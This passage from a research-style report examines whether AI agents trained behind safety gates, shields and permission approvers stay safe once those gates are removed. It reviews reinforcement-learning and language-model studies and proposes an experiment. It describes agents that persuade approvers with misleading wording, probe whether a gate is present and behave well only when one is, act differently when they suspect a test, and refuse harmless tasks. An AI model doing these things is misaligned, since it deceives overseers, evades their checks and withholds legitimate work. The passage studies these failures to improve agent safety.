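| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% | 55% → 42% |
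| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% | 46% → 29% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% | 19% → 28% |

Phi-4 refused too often before training. Training made it more useful but somewhat less safe, including against indirect attacks, which succeeded 39% of the time, up from 28%. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as correcting each model's main weakness. That is a fair description of the gain in usefulness, but the original Phi-4 would have been better for a developer who mainly wanted protection from attacks.

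The pairwise comparisons seem to help. When the researchers scored each attempt separately instead, Qwen2.5 refused 79% of harmful tasks rather than 87%, and 51% of direct attacks succeeded rather than 42%. Without the explicit safety check, it refused only 59% of harmful tasks.

A refusal ends the task even when a person would have approved the action. An agent that can only act or refuse has no middle range like the one in the earlier table, where asking is best.

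### Asking too much

Most other training with simulated users is about asking for information. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) trains agents on deliberately vague tasks with simulated users who have preferences. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, reports that the agent learns to ask clarifying questions only when necessary.

The reward can easily teach an agent to ask all the time. If questions carry no penalty and the approver never refuses a safe request, $c$ and $f$ are 0, and asking earns more reward on average than not asking whenever there is any chance of harm. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026), which trains a customer-service chatbot to collect information, gives +2 for a successful question, −1 for one that the user rejects, and −2 for being too passive. Where the passivity penalty applies, a question that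 the user is certain to reject still scores higher than not asking.

Trainers can limit this in several ways. *IntentRL* (2026) checks whether a question repeats an earlier one and allows at most nine rounds of clarification. Sha and colleagues give no reward if the agent asks about a benign request. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) limits overall cost and adjusts the penalty during training to meet that limit. A trainer could do the same with a target number of permission requests per episode.

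A fixed penalty per question may still be too low when the approver is human. If each request makes the person a little less attentive to the next, an unnecessary question early in the session reduces the protection that every later question provides.

### Asking too little

An agent may also learn never to ask. If the grader checks only the patch, damage elsewhere doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so $L = 0$ for that damage. The left side of the inequality is then negative or zero, so asking doesn't increase the agent's reward even when it carries no penalty.

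On easy tasks, where every attempt in a group passes, even a tiny penalty per question can strongly discourage asking, just as a tiny penalty for false blocks can.

Training can reinforce asking only if the agent sometimes asks. Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and asked what they would do, then gave them the same situation as a task with tools. Every model asked less often when acting than it had said it would. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite said it would ask in 47.5% of cases but asked in 4.2% when acting. At that lower rate, about 71% of groups of eight attempts would contain no question. The two tests differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

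Training may be unnecessary where a developer can state the rule. Given explicit written policies, the three models Pochampally tested chose correctly between acting and asking with 97% to 100% accuracy, averaged across the cases that called for each. Ambiguous situations are harder, and people disagree about them too. Pochampally's three annotators agreed only moderately on when an agent should act, so a trainer who uses such labels as the reward will teach the agent some of the annotators' personal preferences.

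### Persuasive requests

The model writes its own requests, so training can reinforce wording that gets them approved. Whether this leads to harmful persuasion depends mostly on the reward. If the agent is penalized for harm and $L$ is greater than 1, it benefits when the approver refuses a harmful request, because the harm would have lowered its reward more than the refusal does. If the grader does not penalize harm, the agent benefits from any wording that makes the approver agree.

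Persuasion can raise an agent's reward even when the reward penalizes harm, if the approver is too strict. Suppose an approver refuses 10% of safe requests, and the agent finds that adding "this is routine cleanup" gets every safe request approved. With $q = 0.02$ and $L = 10$, the phrase raises the agent's average reward by 0.098 per request. The agent would still gain overall if the phrase reduced the approver's catch rate from 89% to 40%, because that would lower the average reward by only 0.088. Reducing false refusals therefore reduces what the agent can gain from persuasion.

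The random approver in Sha and colleagues' training can't systematically reinforce persuasive wording, because its answers don't depend on the wording. A rule-based approver also can't be persuaded if its rules use only the proposed action and the state of the machine. If the approver is a language model, the trainer can leave out the agent's reasons and show the exact command with a factual preview of its effects. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that such previews would also help people decide, though this too is still a hypothesis. The permission prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describe the action without recommending approval, to avoid encouraging automatic acceptance.

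Language models that stand in for users may also judge agents by the wrong criteria. Oh and colleagues found that the models' trust scores mostly followed how well the agent had done the task and changed little when it took more or less initiative than the user wanted. In a study with 30 people, trust fell sharply after a single such mismatch, even when the outcome was correct. A language-model approver could therefore be too lenient with an agent that does the task well but exceeds its permissions.

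### Learning one approver's habits

An agent that always trains with the same approver may learn what that approver tends to approve instead of what is actually permitted. The Road Runner agent did something like this when it found the corner of the screen where its Blocker made errors.

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* tested one trained agent with five different language models as the simulated user. On a task that involved finding the right functions in a codebase, the agent's productivity score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1. Its proactivity score, which concerns its questions, ranged from 74.9 with GPT-4o to 89.5 with GPT-5. The choice of simulated user therefore seems to affect how an agent asks questions more than how well it does the task.

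Varying the approver during training should help. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* draws its simulated users from a bank of personas. For permission requests, the approvers should vary in wording, patience and strictness, but the task description should specify which permissions apply, so that the agent has a consistent rule to learn. As with other gates, all attempts in a group should have the same approver.

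Simulated approvers make mistakes. *AutoForge* (2025) uses a judge model to detect when a simulated user's error caused a task to fail, so that the error can be left out of training. Training an agent to ask permission would also require checking successful episodes for errors, because an approver that wrongly allows a harmful command may help the agent complete the task.

An agent can learn a shortcut even from a varied set of approvers. To show that a high agreement score can be misleading, Pochampally wrote a three-line keyword rule after seeing the benchmark. Under the rule, the agent asks permission whenever the description contains certain risky words. The rule's decisions matched the annotators' on 69% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. But in 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important detail, such as whether a deletion was permanent, the rule's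 decision changed in only 9 pairs. Training tasks could include such pairs, so that the agent earns full reward only if it moves a file to the trash without asking and asks before deleting the same file permanently.

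## Is an agent trained behind a gate safe once the gate is removed?

Training behind a gate doesn't by itself make an agent safe without one. Whether the agent is safe after the gate is removed depends mostly on whether the training update discouraged the blocked actions or left them out. The direct experiments come from games and small control problems, and the evidence from language models is indirect.

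### Four combinations of training and deployment

A developer can use a gate in training, in deployment, in both or in neither.

| Training | Deployment | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | No gate | The agent avoids harm only as far as the reward penalised it |
| No gate | Gate | The gate stops the hazards it recognises, but it intervenes often and disrupts plans that the agent learned without it |
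| Gate | Gate | The gate stops the same hazards as in training, and the agent has learned to work with it |
| Gate | No gate | Anything from safe behaviour to the original bad habits, depending on how blocked actions entered the update |

The agents that kept slipping into the lava in Pranger and Könighofer's grid, for example, had no gate in either phase.

A gate in training can also affect hazards that it wasn't built to stop. *ShieldNN* (2020) tested three trained driving agents with and without a filter that keeps them away from obstacles. With the filter on, all three were safe from obstacles. But agents that had trained with the filter hit the curb more often, in training and in testing, than an agent that had trained without it.

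### How a blocked habit survives training

A small example shows why an unsafe habit can outlast training. Suppose an agent can choose an unsafe action or one of two safe ones, A and B. All three start with a logit of 0, so each has a probability of 1/3. A mask then hides the unsafe action, and because A earns more reward than B, the agent is trained until it picks A 99% of the time. Each update raises one safe logit by as much as it lowers the other, so A ends at about +2.3 and B at about −2.3, while the unsafe action's logit stays at 0.

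If the developer now removes the mask, the agent picks the unsafe action 9% of the time. This is down from 33% before training, but only because training raised A's logit. If the unsafe action had started with a logit of 2, its unmasked probability would have been 79% before training and 42% after. If A and B earned the same reward, training wouldn't change the unsafe action's probability.

A gate that replaces actions can have the same effect if the trainer records only the substitute. Krasowski and colleagues' PPO agents kept proposing blocked actions when trained this way.

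If a harness replaces every `rm -rf build` the model writes and leaves the original command out of the loss, the model may be as likely to write it after training as before. Without the gate, that command deletes the `build` folder.

Training behind a gate can create a dangerous habit that the model didn't have before. If denial messages are helpful and carry no penalty, the agent can learn to propose doubtful commands and rely on the gate to block the unsafe ones, which will run once the gate is removed.

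### Removing masks after training

Huang and Ontañón trained agents in their strategy game with a mask that hid invalid units, then removed the mask and measured how the same agents performed. With the mask, the agents had earned a return of 40 on every map. Each episode lasted at most 200 turns.

| Map | Return without the mask | Choices of an invalid unit per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 33.5 | 64 |
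| 10×10 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 17.4 | 150 |

The agents kept some of their skill but wasted most of their turns on the larger maps. This fits the example above, because larger maps have more invalid choices whose logits never received a direct gradient. On the largest map, 574 of the 576 squares usually hold no usable unit. If the logits of those 574 squares stayed at 0 while those of the two valid squares changed as A's and B's did, the agent would pick a valid unit less than 2% of the time. It actually picked one on about a quarter of its turns, probably because the squares share most of the network's weights and the agent learned something general about where its units are.

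On the three larger maps, these agents still did much better than those trained with penalties. On the smallest map, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 learned the whole task and chose an invalid unit only about once in 50 episodes, while the agents trained with a mask chose one 64 times per episode once it was removed. So the mask made the task easier to learn, but the penalty, where it worked, also taught agents to avoid invalid moves.

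In the game these mistakes only wasted turns, but in a shell the equivalent could delete files.

A trainer doesn't have to remove a mask to estimate what would happen without it. At each step $t$, the unmasked model gives the permitted choices a total probability $Z_t$. The chance that the same model would get through an unmasked episode without a single forbidden choice is

$$P(\text{no forbidden choice}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{masked}}\Big[\prod_t Z_t\Big]$$

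where the average is over masked episodes. If $Z_t$ is 0.999 at each of 100 tool calls, the result is about 0.905, so nearly 10% of unmasked episodes would include a forbidden choice. The trainer only has to save the probabilities that the mask removes. In long episodes the product varies a lot between runs, so a reliable estimate may need many of them.

### Shields during training or only afterwards

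Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compared three of the four combinations on five simulated control problems: a random walk, a bouncing ball, a car following another car, a voltage converter and an oil pump. Some agents had no shield, some had one from the start of training, and some got one only after training. (The study calls the last two pre-shielding and post-shielding, which is not how most shield research uses those words.)

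In the bouncing-ball problem, the agent has to keep a ball bouncing for two minutes. Every 0.1 seconds it decides whether to hit the ball, and each hit carries a penalty of 1. A first agent, trained without a shield and with a penalty of 1,000 for letting the ball come to rest, learned a strategy that was efficient, at about 48 hits, but not safe.

For the main comparison, the researchers trained agents without a shield, using a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each safety violation. They repeated every training run ten times and tested each trained agent on 1,000 episodes. With low penalties, the unshielded agents controlled their systems most efficiently but broke the safety rules. Higher penalties reduced violations but did not guarantee safety.

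Adding a shield after training fixed the violations but disrupted what the agents had learned. Agents that had trained with the shield did better. The study gives exact figures for the car problem, where the aim is to follow closely without crashing and a lower cost is better:

| Shield | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Added after training, picks a random safe action | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Added after training, picks the safe action closest to the agent's preference | 11,493 | 14.6 |
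| Added after training, picks safe actions to minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Added after training, picks safe actions to minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Present during training | 6,912 | Not applicable |

Choosing better substitutes barely helped, but training with the shield reduced the cost by 39% because the agent could plan around the restrictions.

Brorholt and colleagues don't report what happens when an agent trains with the shield and then drives without it. Their results are a good argument for using the same shield during and after training, but the low cost doesn't show that the agent learned to drive safely. An agent could follow the other car very closely because the shield always forces it to brake in time. Without the shield, that habit might cause a crash.

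### Treating every block as a failure

Some methods aim from the start at an agent that can do without its gate. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use a backup policy $\mu$, such as a controller that brakes a robot to a stop. Let $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ be an estimate of the risk of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the backup then takes over. The gate intervenes when the action is riskier than handing over to the backup immediately, by more than a threshold $\eta$:

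$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta$$

The backup then steers the real robot to safety, but the agent learns from the blocked action it proposed. In the training data, the episode ends at that action with a reward of −1.

This leads to a guarantee for the agent without its gate. Every block in training means a lost point and no further reward, and the agent could have avoided it by choosing a permitted action. A policy that is close to the best possible one in this modified problem therefore can't trigger the gate often, and if it rarely triggers the gate, removing the gate rarely matters. The theorem limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state without the gate, with later steps counting for less, to

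$$\bar{Q}(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\min\{\sigma+\eta,\ 2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\bar{Q}(d_0,\mu)$ is the backup's estimated risk from the starting states, $\sigma$ allows for errors in the risk estimate, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the trained policy's expected return falls short of the best.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a combined error and threshold of only 0.001 adds 10 percentage points to the risk the theorem permits. To add no more than one point through $\varepsilon$, the policy's return must be within 0.01 of the best possible, when returns can be as high as 100. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning can't certify that a policy is this close, so the theorem is more useful for explaining what has to go right than for its numerical limit.

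It also needs at least one permitted action in every state. Otherwise an agent may take a route to a dead end, where the gate blocks every action, because the rewards along the way outweigh the penalty. Without the gate, the same route leads to an unsafe state.

This seems to have happened in one of the experiments. A simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a certain height range. A simple gate predicted the height one action ahead. It prevented every violation during training, but the agent was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think this was probably because the gate sometimes left no permitted action. An agent trained with a gate that planned several steps ahead was consistently safe after the gate was removed.

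A clean training record is therefore very weak evidence that an agent will be safe once the gate is removed. The simple gate had the better training record, with zero violations, but the agent trained behind it was unsafe without it.

A coding agent can easily meet the requirement of having a permitted action, since it can nearly always stop and report the problem. The theorem's assumption that an agent earns nothing after it reaches an unsafe state is harder to meet, because a grader that checks only the patch still gives full reward to an agent that has deleted someone's files. The guarantee also covers only hazards that the gate catches, since the method doesn't teach the agent to avoid the others.

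### Limiting the number of rescues

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the gate won't be available after training. One of its examples is motion-capture equipment that can prevent collisions only inside the laboratory. A program called the "teacher" has several ways to rescue an agent. It chooses which to use at each stage of training and improves its choices based on how earlier agents learned.

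Each rescue method has a set of trigger states. When the agent enters one, the teacher moves it somewhere safe. The agent must keep its expected number of rescues per episode below a limit $\tau$ and its expected number of real failures below $\kappa'$. If the original problem tolerates $\kappa$ failures, an agent that meets these limits is safe enough without the teacher whenever

$$\tau + \kappa' \le \kappa$$

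Without the teacher, an agent can fail only by entering a state where the teacher would have rescued it, or by failing in a way the teacher wouldn't have prevented. Counting every rescue as a failure, along with the actual failures, covers both cases.

The same reasoning limits how often a coding agent can do harm without its gate, if the gate blocks commands after the agent writes them but before they run. A gated episode is identical to an ungated one until the first block. The share of ungated episodes with harm is therefore at most the share of gated episodes with a block, plus the share with harm but no block. If a trainer runs 3,000 gated episodes and sees no blocks and no harm, the ungated harm rate on the same kind of task is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

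False blocks spoil this check. At auto mode's false-block rate, more than half of long episodes would contain one, so the limit would be useless. The trainer can't simply discard the false blocks either, because the agent might have done something harmful later in the episode if the gate hadn't interrupted it. The check works best when the gate's rules are precise, and it works only if the agent has no other sign that the gate has been removed.

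Turchetta and colleagues tested their method on two small problems and measured performance without the teacher. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into the water. A gentle rescue returned the agent to its position one step earlier, and a strict one returned it to the start. Agents trained only with gentle rescues reached the goal but stopped improving, because they had learned to rely on a recovery that the real problem doesn't include. Agents trained only with strict rescues explored too little to reach the goal. Agents trained with gentle rescues first and strict ones later performed best.

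In Lunar Lander, the agent has to land a spacecraft on a pad. The rescue methods left the agent either a narrow or a wide corridor to fly in.

| Training | Average return without rescues | Failures without rescues | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescues | 236 | 7.9% | 1,229 |
| Narrow corridor | 183 | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide corridor | 211 | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| Narrow, then wide | 234 | 10.5% | 1.6 |

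Agents trained behind one fixed gate failed two to four times as often after its removal as agents trained without one. Changing the gate during training removed most of this difference. Agents trained behind a changing gate failed slightly less often than those trained without one when sensors were noisy (10.5% against 11.8%), but slightly more often when the network was simpler (6.6% against 6.1%).

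The gate helped mainly during training, where failures fell from over a thousand to about two. The best gated training produced a final agent only roughly as safe as ungated training did, and an agent that crashes in one landing out of ten isn't safe. The proposition applies to agents that meet the limits, and training doesn't always produce such an agent.

### Fading the shield

A trainer can also remove the gate gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that can't see the full state of their environment. For example, switching on a light is usually safe and useful, but not during a gas leak, which such an agent might not detect. The paper's shield keeps track of every state the agent might be in and permits only actions that are safe in all of them, so the shield can be too cautious.

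Carr and colleagues report that an agent can learn to imitate the shield if the trainer disables it gradually, and that the agent keeps the better performance it gained from shielded training. They suggest this approach for cases where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical. Removing the shield also makes formal analysis easier, because engineers then have to verify only the agent's network. They don't present gradual removal as a substitute for a safety guarantee, and they note that trained agents without a shield still sometimes behave unsafely.

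One way to fade a shield is to apply it at each step with a probability that starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The agent then experiences some of the consequences that the shield had hidden. If it proposes an unsafe action once in 100 steps and the shield is active 90% of the time, about 1,000 unsafe actions will run in 10,000 episodes of 100 steps. That may be acceptable in a disposable sandbox, but fading can't make exploration safe on a live system.

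When a trainer gradually removes the gate, the agent learns from the consequences of harmful commands only if they affect the reward. If the grader checks only the patch, the agent won't learn to avoid deleting a shared folder, even once the gate is completely gone. Training a coding agent this way therefore requires a separate check for damage.

A variant is to remove the gate at random for whole groups of attempts, so that all attempts in a group still face the same rules. An agent that can't tell whether the gate is there has a reason to behave as if it weren't. But the agent may learn to detect the gate, for instance by first trying a mild forbidden command to see if it is denied. It could then behave well only when it finds no gate or, if the damage check has gaps, only when it finds one.

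*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) instead tightens the shield during training, lowering the risk threshold linearly from 0.5 to 0.125. This makes sense when the shield depends on a model that the agent is still learning, because early predictions are unreliable and a strict shield would block too much. But the schedule is meant for learning behind a gate and doesn't prepare an agent for the gate's removal.

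### Evidence from language models

The closest evidence from language models comes from agents that learned caution from reward, with no external gate. Agarwal and colleagues trained their MOSAIC agents in 349 simulated environments, then tested whether the agents' caution carried over to benchmarks with different tools, tasks and kinds of attack.

| Model | Harm score on malicious tasks | Harm score when it didn't refuse | Indirect injection attacks that succeeded |
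|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.58 → 0.52 | 40% → 33% |
| Qwen3 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.59 → 0.62 | 46% → 43% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 0.63 | 28% → 39% |

Some of the caution carried over, most clearly for Qwen2.5, but Phi-4 became less safe on two of these measures. The middle column suggests that training mainly changed how often the agents refused. Once an agent went ahead with a malicious task, it did about as much harm as before, so the training offers little protection when an agent fails to recognise a request as harmful.

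Part of an agent's safety can also come from the scaffolding it runs in. Agarwal and colleagues applied MOSAIC's scaffolding, which includes an explicit safety check and a refusal tool, to GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-4o's refusal rate on malicious tasks rose from 0% to 92%, and GPT-5's rose from 0% to 91%, but the models also began to refuse 19% and 24% of harmless tasks, respectively. A developer who moved such an agent to different scaffolding could lose much of this protection without removing anything that looks like a gate.

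Models may also behave differently when they think nothing real is at stake, as the newer Claude models may have done in Anthropic's recreated incident. An ungated test in an obvious sandbox could therefore make a model look more dangerous than it would be on a real machine. A model that suspects it is in a safety test could equally look safer, like Langlois and Everitt's reward-maximising agent.

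None of this shows what happens when a language model trains behind a command gate and then runs without it, because MOSAIC had no such gate.

### An experiment that would test it

A direct test would start with several copies of one pretrained model and train them on the same coding tasks in disposable sandboxes. The copies would differ only in the gate:

- no gate
- a gate that returns a denial message, with no penalty
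- the same gate with a penalty for each block
- a gate that silently replaces the command
- a gate that fades during training, combined with a check for damage

The researchers would then run every copy and the original model on new tasks, both with the gate on and with it off. With the gate off, its program can still record the commands it would have blocked, while letting them run. Comparing the files before and after each episode would catch damage that the gate's rules miss.

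The tasks should tempt the agent to delete something it shouldn't, such as an old-looking folder on a full disk that someone still uses. They should also include cases where deletion is correct, since an agent that never deletes anything would otherwise look safe. The hazards should include commands that the gate blocked in training, other ways of doing the same damage, and hazards involving unfamiliar tools. An agent that has learned only the gate's patterns would avoid `rm -rf` but not `find build -delete`.

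To measure how the agent's belief about the gate affects its behavior, experimenters would vary the prompt independently of whether a gate is active. They would tell the agent that a gate is active, tell it that none is, or not mention a gate. A large difference in behavior between these prompts would mean that the agent's caution depends on expecting a gate.

The original model is an important baseline. If a copy trained behind a gate does more damage without the gate than the original model does, training has made it reliant on the gate or more willing to take risks in general. The copy trained without a gate helps to separate these explanations. Detecting a rise in harmful episodes from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 episodes per condition. Several training runs per condition would also be necessary, because all the episodes from one run share the same weights and an unusual run could distort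 the result.

### Should the gate stay?

Many shield researchers would keep the gate on permanently. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield has to stay in place after training, and *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also aims to block unsafe actions both during and after training. Its method computes each new shield while the agent is still carrying out its previous decision, and it never blocks the safest available action, so the agent can always act.

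*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) makes a stronger case, based on robots that compete in a simulated game. Its filter looks for the safe action closest to the one the robot proposed, and switches to a fallback policy if it finds none. The researchers call it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the robot learns to work with the filter and to choose strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. Removing the filter would waste part of what the robot had learned.

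The general argument for keeping the gate is that its protection doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Learned avoidance can fade, as it did for the Pong agent in *Trial without Error*, and later training on other tasks could weaken it too. Command lists also take so little computation that there is rarely a good reason to remove them.

One reason to want an agent that doesn't need its gate is that the gate may be missing. Wagener and colleagues mention gates that need heavy computation available only in training. Software can also fail to install a restriction, as happened in Amazon's sandboxes. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't make anyone else run it behind a gate. Even a working gate misses some hazards, including any workarounds that training has reinforced, and then only the agent's own habits can prevent harm.

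A developer can train an agent to manage without a gate and still deploy it with one, which seems the sensible default for a coding agent. The two aims sometimes conflict, because an agent that can rely on its gate does best by working right up to the limit, like a car that follows closely because the shield will brake, while an agent that may lose its gate needs a safety margin. How much task performance to give up for that margin depends on how likely the gate is to be missing and how much damage the agent could do without it.
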